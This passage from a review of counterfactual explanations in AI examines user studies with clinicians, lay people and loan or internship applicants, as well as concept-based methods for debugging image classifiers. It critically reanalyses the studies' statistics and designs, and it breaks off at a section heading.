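Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, gave counterfactuals to people doing a task with known answers. The participants were seven therapists, who averaged 12.85 years of experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with none. They watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking, then scored from 0 to 2 how far the patients could move and whether they compensated with other joints, such as by leaning the trunk. An expert therapist's scores served as the right answers.

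Participants first scored each video alone, then saw a neural network's score with an explanation and gave a final score. Every participant worked under two conditions. In one, the explanation was a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three features that had mattered most to the network, such as the angle of the shoulder. Lee and Chew call these "salient features", and showing them is a form of feature attribution. In the other, participants saw the same chart and up to three counterfactuals from DiCE, which described in words how the measurements would have to change for the network to give a different score.

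Each condition had eight cases, and the network was right on three and wrong on five. No control condition showed the network's advice without an explanation, so the study measures what counterfactuals add to feature attributions, not what they add to advice alone.

Right advice generally improved people's scores and wrong advice made them worse. Lee and Chew measure performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a person identifies with the share of those identifications that are correct, and here runs up to 100. The table also shows how participants' final decisions differed between the conditions. The paper gives the counts, and the number of right and wrong outputs each group saw can be worked out from the study's design.

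| | Therapists (7) | Lay people (10) | Everyone (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in F1 after wrong advice, features only | 8.6 | 18.0 | – |
| Fall in F1 after wrong advice, counterfactuals added | 2.8 | 14.0 | – |
| Fewer agreements with wrong outputs when counterfactuals were added | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 | 39 of 85 |
| Fewer agreements with right outputs when counterfactuals were added | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 | 10 of 51 |
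| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 | 29 of 136 |

### What the 21% counts

Lee and Chew write in their abstract that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with salient features. That figure, the 29 of 136 in the bottom row, is the gain from rejecting more wrong outputs minus the loss from rejecting more right ones, as a share of all decisions, so it doesn't measure over-reliance. Elsewhere, they report that agreement with wrong outputs fell by 19% for therapists (11 of 56) and 35% for lay people (28 of 80), again as a share of all decisions. As a share of the wrong outputs alone, the falls were 31 and 56 percentage points.

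So the fall in over-reliance was larger than the headline figure, but the therapists' agreement with the network also fell by 29 points (6 cases in 21) when it was right, almost as much as the 31-point fall when it was wrong. The counterfactuals seem to have made them more sceptical in general, and their decisions improved only because most of the advice was wrong. If these rates held elsewhere, adding counterfactuals would make therapists' decisions less accurate whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. For the lay people, who were more selective, the threshold would be about 81%. The network's F1 scores on patients it had not trained on were 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation, so in ordinary use it would presumably be right far more often than the three times in eight in this study.

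The lay people's result has a different problem. They rejected 28 more of the 50 wrong outputs with counterfactuals than without, but their F1 fell by only four points less. One possible reason is that every rejection of a wrong output is counted as a right decision, although on a three-value scale somebody can reject a wrong 2 and give a wrong 0. Participants also agreed less with each other after seeing wrong outputs with counterfactuals, which is unexpected if they were converging on the right answer. Alternatively, participants may have happened to start with better unaided scores in the counterfactual condition. In either case, people who rejected wrong advice didn't always judge the patient correctly.

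Seven therapists are too few for firm conclusions. Their net gain was five decisions, fewer than one each, and Lee and Chew report it as significant only at the 10% level. The whole fall in over-reliance could have come from three therapists who each rejected four more wrong outputs. The result for all 17 participants is statistically stronger (p < 0.01), but most of it comes from students. The results justify a larger study, preferably with an AI-only control and a realistic share of correct advice.

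Lee and Chew also argue that counterfactuals gave people a more accurate view of the network. Participants rated their trust in it at about 74 out of 100 with salient features and 45 with counterfactuals, and the network was right on 37.5% of the cases. But a fall in trust makes it more accurate only if people trusted the system too much before. If the network had been right on 87.5% of the cases, the same ratings would have meant that counterfactuals made people's trust less accurate.

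Lee and Chew's explanation is that counterfactuals act as a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Participants did take longer with counterfactuals, averaging 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. They also found the system more frustrating and less useful. They may have spent the extra time thinking harder about the patient, but they also had more text to read, and one therapist said it could be more confusing.

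### X-rays that show the finding disappear

Radiologists can look at a counterfactual instead of reading it. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, turned chest X-rays into short animations in which whatever made a classifier report a disease gradually fades. Their method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. If z is the compressed image, D the part that rebuilds it and f the classifier, the method computes

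z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

and rebuilds an image from each z_λ. The derivative gives the direction in which the classifier's prediction rises fastest, so making λ more and more negative removes the signs of disease step by step. Changing the pixels directly would tend to produce an adversarial perturbation that nobody could see. The autoencoder prevents this because it can only build images that look roughly like X-rays.

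Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years' experience, each rated their confidence in 240 predictions on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated each prediction twice, once with three kinds of attribution map and once with the animation and a heat map. Half of the predictions were false positives, in which the classifier reported a disease that was absent according to the image's label. One radiologist's initials match those of Evan Zucker, a co-author of the paper, so that radiologist may not have been neutral about the method.

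With the animation, the radiologists' confidence in correct findings rose by 0.15 points (p = 0.01), a small effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. Their confidence in false findings rose by 0.04 points, which was not significant (p = 0.57). These results don't show that the animations helped the radiologists tell correct findings from false ones, because that depends on the difference between the two changes. The difference is 0.11 points, and the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.09 if every reading counts as independent, so it could easily be chance. Cohen and colleagues had expected confidence in false findings to fall. They say the result raises concerns about overconfidence, although some of the labels may have been wrong.

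The animations looked more useful for some diseases than for others. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short paper about the same experiment, reports that for masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for true findings and fell by 0.15 for false ones. This was the best result among six diseases, and each figure is based on only 40 ratings. Sometimes the classifier had mistaken a port, a small medical device, for a mass, and the animation made this obvious by shrinking the port. One radiologist also believed that the classifier sometimes reported a collapsed lung just because there was a chest tube, which is a treatment for the condition. But the same radiologist said the classifier did poorly on collapsed lungs under both kinds of explanation, so this insight can't be attributed to the animation alone.

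### More recent work with clinicians

Research on explanations for clinicians has grown, but little of it tests counterfactuals separately. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews studies of many kinds of explanation. Of 34 that measured decisions, 23 (68%) reported better diagnostic performance, and four found no significant change. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. Some of the gains include the benefit of the AI's advice as well as its explanations. In one study, accuracy on neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians got AI assistance that included explanations.

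Some clinical studies compare clinicians who see explanations with clinicians who don't. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. Some kinds of explanation can therefore help clinicians, so the results for judges shouldn't be taken as typical of all professionals.

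### Role, task and form

Profession alone doesn't explain the difference between the therapists' and judges' results. In Lee and Chew's study, lay participants changed their behaviour at least as much as the therapists did, so clinical training wasn't what made the counterfactuals influential. Legal training can't be the only obstacle to using them either, because counterfactuals didn't improve lay people's ratings overall in the reoffending study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

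Experience may still matter because it affects trust. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment with dermatologists, those with more medical experience trusted and relied on an AI system less. The judges had long careers and had held opinions about this tool for years. The therapists were also experienced, but the system was new to them, so they had more reason to pay attention to information about it.

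The task probably matters more. A counterfactual about a stroke patient describes a movement, such as a smaller bend of the elbow, that a therapist can compare with the video. A radiologist can see whether the object that shrinks in a counterfactual is a tumour or a port. A judge who reads that one fewer conviction would have changed the recommendation learns how the tool works, but can't check that against anything in the case file.

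The studies also differed in how easily they could show a benefit from counterfactuals. Lee and Chew's participants saw mostly wrong advice, so becoming more sceptical helped them. The judges had already made their decisions with the recommendation in view, and none of the recommendations was known to be wrong, so the study could not have shown that any increase in scepticism was an improvement.

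The form of the explanation could be improved in both studies. Lee and Chew cite earlier work in which clinicians understood counterfactuals better with graphics than in text alone. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) presents counterfactuals for recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The medical experts consulted preferred one counterfactual with the relevant parts highlighted to several at once, and they wanted to choose which alternative diagnosis to explore. The researchers didn't test whether meeting these preferences led to better diagnoses.

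The judge who was most open to counterfactuals suggested a similar use. If a defendant missed a hearing more than two years ago but has since been through treatment and turned his life around, the judge might want to know what the tool would recommend without the missed hearing. The judge already has a reason to doubt that the missed hearing should count, and uses the counterfactual to find out how much it affected the recommendation.

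## False conclusions people draw from counterfactuals

The judges in the bail study at first mistook counterfactuals for facts about the defendant. But people who understand that a counterfactual is hypothetical can still draw false conclusions from an accurate one. They may think the feature it mentions affects the outcome in the real world, that this feature matters more to the model than others do, or that the change it describes is the one they should make.

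### Would an office plant raise your salary?

People with high salaries are more likely to rent penthouses, so a model could reasonably use penthouse rental to predict salaries. Even if the model would have predicted a higher salary for somebody had he rented a penthouse, renting one wouldn't necessarily get him a pay rise.

Counterfactuals may encourage this mistake, because people often judge causes by comparing what happened with an alternative. In one experiment, people considered a runner who sprained her ankle, took a painkiller that causes fatigue and lost her race. They blamed the painkiller more for the loss if she could have taken one without that side effect than if the alternative would have tired her too.

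In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. Participants considered nine factors. Two, an advanced degree and his job sector, plausibly affect salary. Others, such as expensive clothes and a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary, and an office plant probably has nothing to do with salary.

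The control group read nothing about AI. A second group read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000. Participants rated each factor from 0 to 100 on whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and on whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to increase his salary. The first rating measures belief that the factor is correlated with salary, and the second roughly measures belief that it causes a higher salary.

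People who saw counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the changes than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both), which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.74). But compared with seeing the AI's prediction alone, seeing counterfactuals did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.36). Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations specifically changed people's beliefs about causes. The effect on recommendations was absent for the degree and the sector, probably because people already recommended them strongly.

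The experiment is weaker evidence that the counterfactual form itself caused the mistake. The counterfactual group learned that changing any one factor would have moved Tom across the £30,000 line, while the prediction group didn't know how much any factor mattered to the AI. People who learned the same thing in another form, such as a high feature attribution for office plants, might have made the same mistake. Participants were also looking for ways to help Tom when they came across the AI, so it was natural to read its explanations as suggestions.

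The p-values are probably too small as well. Tešić and Hahn report an effect size of η² = 0.03 for the first experiment. For the test they used, the usual formula is

η² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k)

where H is the test statistic, k the number of groups and n the number of observations. With H = 27 and k = 3, this gives 0.28 for 93 people but 0.03 for 837 ratings, which is 93 people times nine factors. So the tests seem to have treated every rating as independent, although each person gave nine. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, nine of them carry only as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.2), or about 3.5, independent ratings. The difference between the groups in the first experiment is large enough that it may well survive a correction, but the closer results in the second experiment are less secure.

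### Warning people about correlation

In that second experiment, Tešić and Hahn repeated the three conditions with 271 new people and gave half of them a warning. In the counterfactual condition, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations described only these correlations. Participants read it on a separate page, then saw a reminder before answering the questions.

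The warning made people who saw counterfactuals less willing to recommend the changes (p = 0.01), and their ratings no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the AI's prediction.

The warning corrected the error only partly, because in this experiment the prediction alone had already made people more willing to recommend the changes than the control group was (p < 0.001, according to the paper's table of comparisons). Counterfactuals increased that willingness further (p = 0.02), and the warning removed roughly this further increase. People who saw counterfactuals with the warning were still more willing to recommend the changes than people who saw a similar warning and no AI (p = 0.002). Some of the error therefore seems to come from learning that an AI uses a factor at all.

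A one-sentence warning about correlation in a bank's refusal letter would probably help less than the warning did in Tešić and Hahn's study, where participants saw it repeatedly and had little else to read.

### Which features matter most to the model

People can also read too much into a counterfactual even when they know it is only about the model. Suppose a health app rates a person at high risk of a disease and explains that it would have rated her at low risk if her glucose had been 150 and her body mass index (BMI) 30. She might conclude that glucose and BMI contributed most to her result, but this doesn't follow. In the first section's example, the closest change differed across the three invented pools of loan applicants even though the lender's rule stayed the same.

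In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested how often people make such inferences. They showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of models that predict disease risk from measurements such as glucose, blood pressure and age. One explanation was a counterfactual. The others were a chart of each feature's overall importance to the model, a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied (a decision surface), and the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree.

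For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to only one of them. For the counterfactual, the statement without an answer was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors in this person's result, so the correct response was "impossible to infer".

| Explanation | Right about what it contained | Recognised what it left out |
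|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are derived from the paper's regression coefficients. With the counterfactual, 61% of people failed to recognise that they couldn't tell which features mattered most, but this error rate was still significantly lower than for any of the other explanations. Xuan and colleagues' main conclusion is that the explanations people understand best also mislead them most.

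For counterfactuals, however, the lower error rate may just reflect confusion. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than the chart or the map and rated them the least detailed of the four. A confused person may answer "cannot infer" without having noticed any limitation. Guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so being right 39% of the time isn't good evidence that people understood what the counterfactual left out.

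The 53% may underestimate how well people understood the counterfactuals. The researchers counted as true the statement that the result would not have changed if the person's glucose had been 160 and her BMI 35. This follows only if the counterfactual describes the smallest change that would alter the result. Xuan and colleagues define counterfactuals that way, but they generated theirs with a method designed to find realistic and feasible ones, which don't necessarily make the smallest change. Without a guarantee that they do, "cannot infer" is a sensible answer to this statement too.

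A search for a small change tends to pick features to which the model is sensitive, so a feature's appearance in a counterfactual is some evidence that it is important. People make the mistake of treating this evidence as conclusive. When the explanation was feature importance or the model itself, people who over-interpreted it were significantly more confident than those who didn't, but for counterfactuals the difference was not significant.

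### From one case to its neighbours

The question about BMI and glucose concerned a single person. People may also generalise from one case to others, as the refused applicant would if she assumed that anyone who earns £50,000 will get a loan.

VanNostrand and colleagues found signs of this when they asked participants how they had answered questions about a lender's model. Of the 125 people who saw a single altered application, 45 said they judged other applications by how close they were to it. But an application close to an approved one can still be rejected, and a distant one may be approved. Participants also had to guess how close was close enough.

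People who saw one altered application averaged 5.46 correct answers out of 12, where guessing would give about four. They could hardly use the explanation to work out which change would get an application approved, whether a new application would succeed, or which feature was closest to causing a rejection. Those who saw a region of successful applications averaged 9.24, about 1.8 standard deviations higher.

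Every question concerned an application related to the one explained, so the answers don't show whether people generalise from one counterfactual to the whole model. The tendency also occurs with other kinds of explanation. Xuan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people drew conclusions about a whole model from feature attributions for individual cases.

### From "would have been approved" to "do this"

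A refused loan applicant has a practical reason to read a counterfactual as advice. If she is told that the lender would have approved her with an income of £50,000, she may conclude that she should earn £50,000 and apply again. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) examined the hidden assumptions behind this inference. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) summarises their argument and builds an experiment on it.

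One assumption is that the features are independent, so raising the applicant's income leaves her time in the job unchanged. Another is that the data show how hard each change would be. The distance measures in the first section depend on how much people differ in income or time in a job, so they give little indication of whether this applicant could find another £10,000 a year more easily than she could wait two years.

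Reading the counterfactual as advice also assumes that the model is static (the lender will still use the same rule when she reapplies) and monotonic (exceeding a target can't hurt). Her lender's rule is monotonic in income, but many models are not. In an example from VanNostrand and colleagues' study, the region of guaranteed approval covered incomes from $412 to $1,013, so an applicant who earned more had no guarantee.

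The software can use only the information in its data. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of an applicant who could get a loan by earning $10,000 more but can't take extra shifts because she has to look after her children. She might get the same loan by using less of her credit limit, but she may never find this out if the explanation mentions only income.

### Getting an internship in time

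Upadhyay and colleagues tested what happens when an applicant's circumstances clash with the suggested change. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been rejected for internships. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a simple model selected students using a weighted sum of their stars.

Participants chose up to four courses, each worth one extra star in a skill, from a timetable covering three semesters. They earned a bonus if the new application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could finish the courses sooner. They knew that these students were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out. The model had no information about the rent or the timetable.

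The main experiment compared two kinds of explanation, both presented as feedback from the hiring manager. The counterfactual explanation described one improved set of skills that would have got the student accepted. The other explanation ranked the three most important skills, similar to the reason codes that lenders in the United States use to explain credit scores. Each of the 100 participants in the analysis worked with both kinds.

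In half the tasks, the student could complete the courses in the counterfactual in two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different combination would have succeeded in two.

| Result | Counterfactual | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters, suggestion fits the timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters, suggestion clashes with it | 2.90 | 2.47 |

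Most people who saw a counterfactual followed it closely. When the suggestion clashed with the timetable, roughly nine in ten successful plans based on counterfactuals took the extra semester, compared with about half of successful plans based on lists (p < 0.0001). The averages cover only accepted applications. In comments about the last task, people who had seen a list mentioned time more often than people who had seen a counterfactual.

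Counterfactuals did not significantly increase the number of accepted applications (p = 0.57), even though anyone who copied one exactly was sure to be accepted. Some participants departed from the suggestion to save time and guessed which other courses would make up for the change. One of them assumed that the skill with the largest suggested improvement was the most important, an inference similar to the one Xuan and colleagues studied.

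Upadhyay and colleagues rightly describe the result as proof that counterfactuals can lead to worse outcomes. How often they would do so outside the experiment depends on how often the suggested change suits the applicant. Counterfactuals were better than lists by 0.08 semesters when the change suited the timetable, but worse by 0.43 semesters when it didn't. On these figures, counterfactuals would produce slower plans on average if the change clashed with the timetable in more than about 16% of cases.

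The task also favoured the ranked list because each skill had the same weight for every student, so the order was a good guide to which courses to take. If the value of one skill depended on another, as with the plants in the Alien Zoo, a ranking would be less useful. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either kind of explanation helped.

Participants preferred counterfactuals to lists by 74% to 26%. As with SafeLimit, how much people liked an explanation did not reliably show how much it helped them.

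### Seven correct explanations of one rejection

Every student in the internship experiment had seven successful combinations of courses, and the counterfactual showed one. The weights were 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so call the skills A, B, C and D in that order. An invented student with no stars in A, who is 2.35 points short, can also succeed in exactly seven ways:

| Courses | Points gained |
|---|---|
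| A, A, A | 2.4 |
| A, A, B, C | 2.4 |
| A, A, B, B | 2.6 |
| A, A, A, D | 2.6 |
| A, A, A, C | 2.7 |
| A, A, A, B | 2.9 |
| A, A, A, A | 3.2 |

Software that minimises the total number of stars will suggest three courses in A. Software that minimises straight-line distance will suggest two in A and one each in B and C, because 2² + 1² + 1² = 6 is less than 3² = 9. Both explanations are correct, but the student might conclude from the first that only A matters, or from the second that B and C matter equally, though B is worth considerably more. If the timetable offers only two courses in A this year and none in C, she needs the combination with two courses in B, which neither explanation includes.

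Whoever writes the software makes this choice, usually without knowing the student. The choice also affects what people believe about the model. Xuan and colleagues found that most people don't realise that the features in a counterfactual may not be the most important ones. A lender could exploit this without saying anything false, for example by telling refused applicants about their time in the job and never mentioning income, which would leave them thinking that they can only wait. Developers can even build models whose counterfactuals hide the models' unequal treatment of different groups.

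### Can better explanations prevent these errors?

The evidence partly supports one defence of counterfactuals, which is that most misunderstandings arise when a single counterfactual is shown without explanation, and that clearer wording, ranges of values and several alternatives would prevent them. However, no single improvement prevents all the errors.

Wording is the least reliable remedy. Tešić and Hahn's explanations already stated that the AI system would have *predicted* a higher salary, yet people still became more willing to recommend office plants. The explicit warning worked better, but it addressed only the confusion between correlation and cause. Xuan and colleagues doubt that disclaimers can solve the wider problem, because an explanation leaves out too much to list.

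Ranges help people judge similar cases. In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, only 14 of the 127 people who saw ranges relied on closeness, while 59 described checking whether an application's values fell within them. Those who didn't look for a match on every range tended to think that satisfying more ranges made an application more likely to succeed. VanNostrand and colleagues consider this belief correct, but only an application that satisfied every range was sure to be approved.

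VanNostrand and colleagues also report that people who felt they understood the model better, and those who were more confident, tended to score higher. This is weaker evidence that people can judge their own performance than it seems, because the analysis combined people who saw regions with people who saw single applications. Seeing regions raised perceived understanding, confidence and scores, which would produce a correlation even if nobody could tell how well they were doing.

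Ranges also don't show every change that would succeed. For the invented student, a region might require at least two more stars in A, one in B and one in C. Every point in it would succeed, but it would exclude the plan with two courses in A and two in B. Ranges don't explain why a change would work, either. Across all versions of the loan study, the suggested values puzzled 69 of the 252 participants, for instance when a larger loan would have been approved and a smaller one wasn't. A few suspected that the lender was predatory.

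Showing several counterfactuals is the most direct way to avoid having to choose one, and some evidence supports it. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment on loan applications in which people understood more from several altered applications than from one. In their third experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues found that more applications succeeded when participants saw two counterfactuals than when they saw the ranked list. But when the timetable clashed with the suggestions, people who saw two counterfactuals still produced slower plans than people who saw the list. Two examples out of seven may not include the one a student needs.

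More examples would help with that, but institutions may refuse to provide them because they also reveal the model. Someone who learns that either £50,000 or five years in the job would have been just enough can work out that this lender values £10,000 of income as much as two years of employment. With enough examples, applicants could reconstruct the whole rule and perhaps find ways to satisfy it without becoming more likely to repay.

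An applicant could instead state her constraints and let the software search within them, as players did in the later version of the Alien Zoo. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a tool, GAM Coach, that does this for loan applicants. People found it useful and preferred its personalised plans to the standard ones, but the evaluation relied on their opinions, so it doesn't show whether the plans were better.

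Xuan and colleagues propose pairing a counterfactual with a chart of feature importance, so that people need not guess which features matter. This is a sensible way to prevent wrong guesses about importance, but people were less likely to recognise the limits of the chart than those of the other explanations. Many wrongly thought it showed whether raising a feature would increase or reduce the predicted risk. VanNostrand and colleagues cite two studies in which people rated decisions as fairer when they saw counterfactuals combined with feature importance than when they saw other explanations, but a higher fairness rating doesn't show that people understood the decisions better.

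## Explaining a model's individual errors

People who decide with a model's advice can only accept or reject each output, but developers can change the model, so they want to know why it made a mistake. They have to notice the error, find its cause, confirm that cause, and fix it. A counterfactual can help more with some of these steps than with others.

Suppose the lender in the first section refused the loan by mistake, because a clerk had recorded a missed payment that never happened. A counterfactual is unlikely to help anybody notice the mistake, because in debugging the target output is the right answer, which somebody must already know. But a counterfactual can sometimes expose a fault in an output that nobody has questioned, as happened when changing law students' race altered their predicted grades.

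Counterfactuals are more useful for finding the cause of an error, because they suggest where to look. The software could show that a refused applicant would have been accepted with an income of £50,000, five years in the job or no missed payment on record, but only the last of these points to the fault. A developer who saw only the first might spend a week studying how the model treats income.

A developer can make the suggested change and run the model again, but this confirms only that the change corrects the output. A higher income would have corrected it too. To confirm the cause of the error, the bank has to check something outside the explanation, in this case the applicant's payment history. With a neural network, a developer might test whether the model also makes errors on other inputs with the suspected property.

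Fixing an error may be as simple as correcting a record. If the model has learned the wrong thing, developers may have to collect new data and retrain it, then check that they have fixed similar cases without breaking others. A counterfactual can suggest which data to collect, but it doesn't show whether the fix worked.

### Changing concepts instead of pixels

The closest counterfactual for a photograph can look identical to the original. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) therefore introduces CCE, a method that looks for changes in concepts people have words for, such as snow or stripes. In the paper's opening example, a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, and CCE finds that more stripes and fewer polka dots would have helped correct the error.

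CCE splits the network in two. The lower part, b, turns an image x into a list of numbers called a representation. The upper part, t, turns the representation into a probability for each class. CCE changes the representation b(x) rather than the image.

It first needs a direction in the representation for each concept. For snow, the researchers took 100 images with snow and 100 without, and trained a simple classifier to separate their representations with a flat boundary. The vector c at right angles to the boundary points towards more snow. An image's signed distance from the boundary, called its margin, measures how much snow the network registers in it:

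m = c · b(x) + φ

where φ is a constant that sets the position of the boundary. They did this for 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur, and kept the 168 that the classifiers could recognise in new images at least 70% of the time.

The second stage searches for a weight w_i for each concept:

minimise over w: L(y, t(b(x) + Σ w_i d_i c_i)) + α Σ |w_i| + β √(Σ w_i²)

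subject to w_i^min ≤ w_i ≤ w_i^max

L is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probability of the correct class y rises. The scale is set by d_i, the largest margin in the example images, so a weight of 1 for snow adds as much snow as the snowiest example contains. The α penalty keeps most weights at exactly zero, so the explanation involves few concepts, and the β penalty discourages large weights. In most experiments the researchers set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

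The limits keep the changes realistic. The search can't add a concept that is already in the image or remove one that is absent. It also can't add more of a concept than the examples contained, so the concept's weight can't exceed (d_i − m_i) / d_i. For example, if an image has a snow margin (m_i) of −0.5 and the snowiest example has a margin (d_i) of 2, the weight for snow can't exceed 1.25.

Suppose a network learned about dogs mostly from pictures taken in snow and now misclassifies a dog on a sofa. Its log-odds of "dog" are −1 + 4 × (weight for snow) + 2 × (weight for muzzle). Before any change, the probability of "dog" is 27%. A unit of snow raises the log-odds twice as much as a unit of muzzle, at the same penalty, so the search puts all the weight on snow. It stops at a weight of about 1.14, where the probability is 97%. A developer sees that snow has the largest weight and suspects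 that the network has been using it to recognise dogs. If the dog had already been lying in snow, the limit would have kept the snow weight at zero and the search would have had to use the muzzle.

The result describes a change to the network's internal numbers, and that change might not match any real photograph. A developer could test separately whether a picture of the same dog in snow would get the right label.

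### Twenty networks with known faults

To test whether CCE finds the true causes of errors, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks with known faults. Each was based on ResNet18, a small network by current standards, and was trained on 750 images to distinguish cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each set of training images, one animal appeared only with a particular object or setting, which the network could use as a shortcut. The network whose training images showed dogs only in snow recognised 76% of dogs in snow and 12% of dogs elsewhere.

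The researchers then collected 50 misclassified images per network, all showing the affected animal without its usual companion. They counted how often the planted concept was among a method's three highest-ranked concepts.

| Method | Planted concept in the top three | Average of the median ranks |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |
| CCE, testing one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX, an earlier concept-based method | 73% | 4.63 |
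| CCE on a network with no planted shortcut | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |
| Conceptual sensitivity score | 0.3% | 76.5 |

CCE clearly works much better than chance, but its lead over the simpler alternatives is less certain. Most of its advantage over testing one concept at a time comes from the network trained on dogs with chairs, where CCE scored 98% and the simpler method scored 36%. Across all 20 networks, CCE did better on six, worse on seven and equally well on seven. The researchers had to write their own version of CoCoX, another alternative, because the published code didn't include the algorithm, and they left out a part that relied on a separate set of concepts for each class. The conceptual sensitivity score, also used for comparison, wasn't designed for single images.

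A high score also doesn't mean that CCE explained each error correctly. Across the 20 networks, accuracy averaged 82% on images with the planted concept and 50% on images without it. If the problems behind the 18% error rate in the first group were equally common in the second, they would account for about 18 of every 50 errors there. Yet CCE put the planted concept in its top three for 95% of errors. That could happen if adding snow pushes almost any picture towards "dog", whatever caused the error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that CCE can find a network's shortcut than that it can explain a particular mistake.

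The method depends on having the right concepts in its library. When the researchers removed snow from the library, the highest-ranked concepts for the network trained on snowy dogs were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. A developer might guess snow from "mountain", or might look for a problem with vehicles. For bears photographed with chairs, the top concepts after "chair" was removed were food, candlestick, plate, lamp and fabric, which does suggest a dining room. The method coped better with weaker shortcuts, and still found the planted concept for most of the networks when only about 20% of the affected animal's training images contained it.

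These results test the algorithm but don't show that developers debug better with it, because no developer had to interpret a ranking, check the suspected cause or repair a network. Abid and colleagues left user studies to future work. CoCoX was tested on people, including 20 machine-learning experts, but *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* points out that these experts were split among ten conditions. The favourable result for experts therefore rests on two people who each judged five images.

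### Medical images and newer methods

Abid and colleagues also applied CCE to faults they had not planted, including those of a network that classified photographs of skin into 114 conditions. For allergic contact dermatitis, the network's training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin tones and only 24 of the darkest. In 23 of 24 misclassified images of this condition on dark skin, CCE ranked "dark skin type" among the three concepts whose removal would have helped most to correct the prediction.

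The shortage of images of dark skin in the data is a plausible cause of these errors. But the network's overall accuracy was only 20%, and nearly half of the images showed light skin, so it must have misclassified most of those too. Some of the errors on dark skin probably had nothing to do with skin tone.

The researchers also tested a network that had been trained to detect collapsed lungs using only frontal chest X-rays. They gave it side views from another hospital, and for all 150 errors they examined, "lateral view" was the concept with the most negative weight. They already knew that the training data had no side views and had put that concept in the library, so the result tests the method more than it reveals a new problem. A developer who didn't suspect the viewing angle might not have included the concept.

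Clinicians judged the explanations plausible, which is useful but doesn't confirm that they identify the cause of an error. For skin images, CCE sometimes suggested concepts that look irrelevant, such as water or an ashcan. The researchers think these may resemble relevant skin textures, and say that a practitioner can easily discard them. Doing so is risky when debugging, because a concept that looks irrelevant can still cause an error, as snow can when a model misclassifies a dog.

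More recent methods address some of these weaknesses. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) learn concepts from captions using CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same way, so nobody has to collect 200 pictures for each concept. Their software then erases concepts from an image's representation to find the smallest sets whose removal changes the prediction, and the smallest sets that preserve it when all the others are erased. In one of their examples, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction "ship", which would worry a developer whose classifier also has to recognise ships at sea.

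Removing a concept and adding one can give different impressions of a model, so it helps to know which concepts are sufficient for a prediction. In one case from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), removing a concept from a picture of a driveway left the prediction unchanged, but then adding another changed it to "runway". Developers can also see such changes as pictures with the image generator from *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), which lets users switch concepts on and off and alters only the relevant parts of the picture.

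Canizales and colleagues found that a few short explanations covered most of the images they examined and also applied to new ones. This is a test of the algorithm, as were the tests with planted shortcuts. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) also tests algorithms. It compares search strategies for systems that combine software with physical machinery, measuring how often each strategy produces valid counterfactuals.

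### Why was the sales forecast so wrong?

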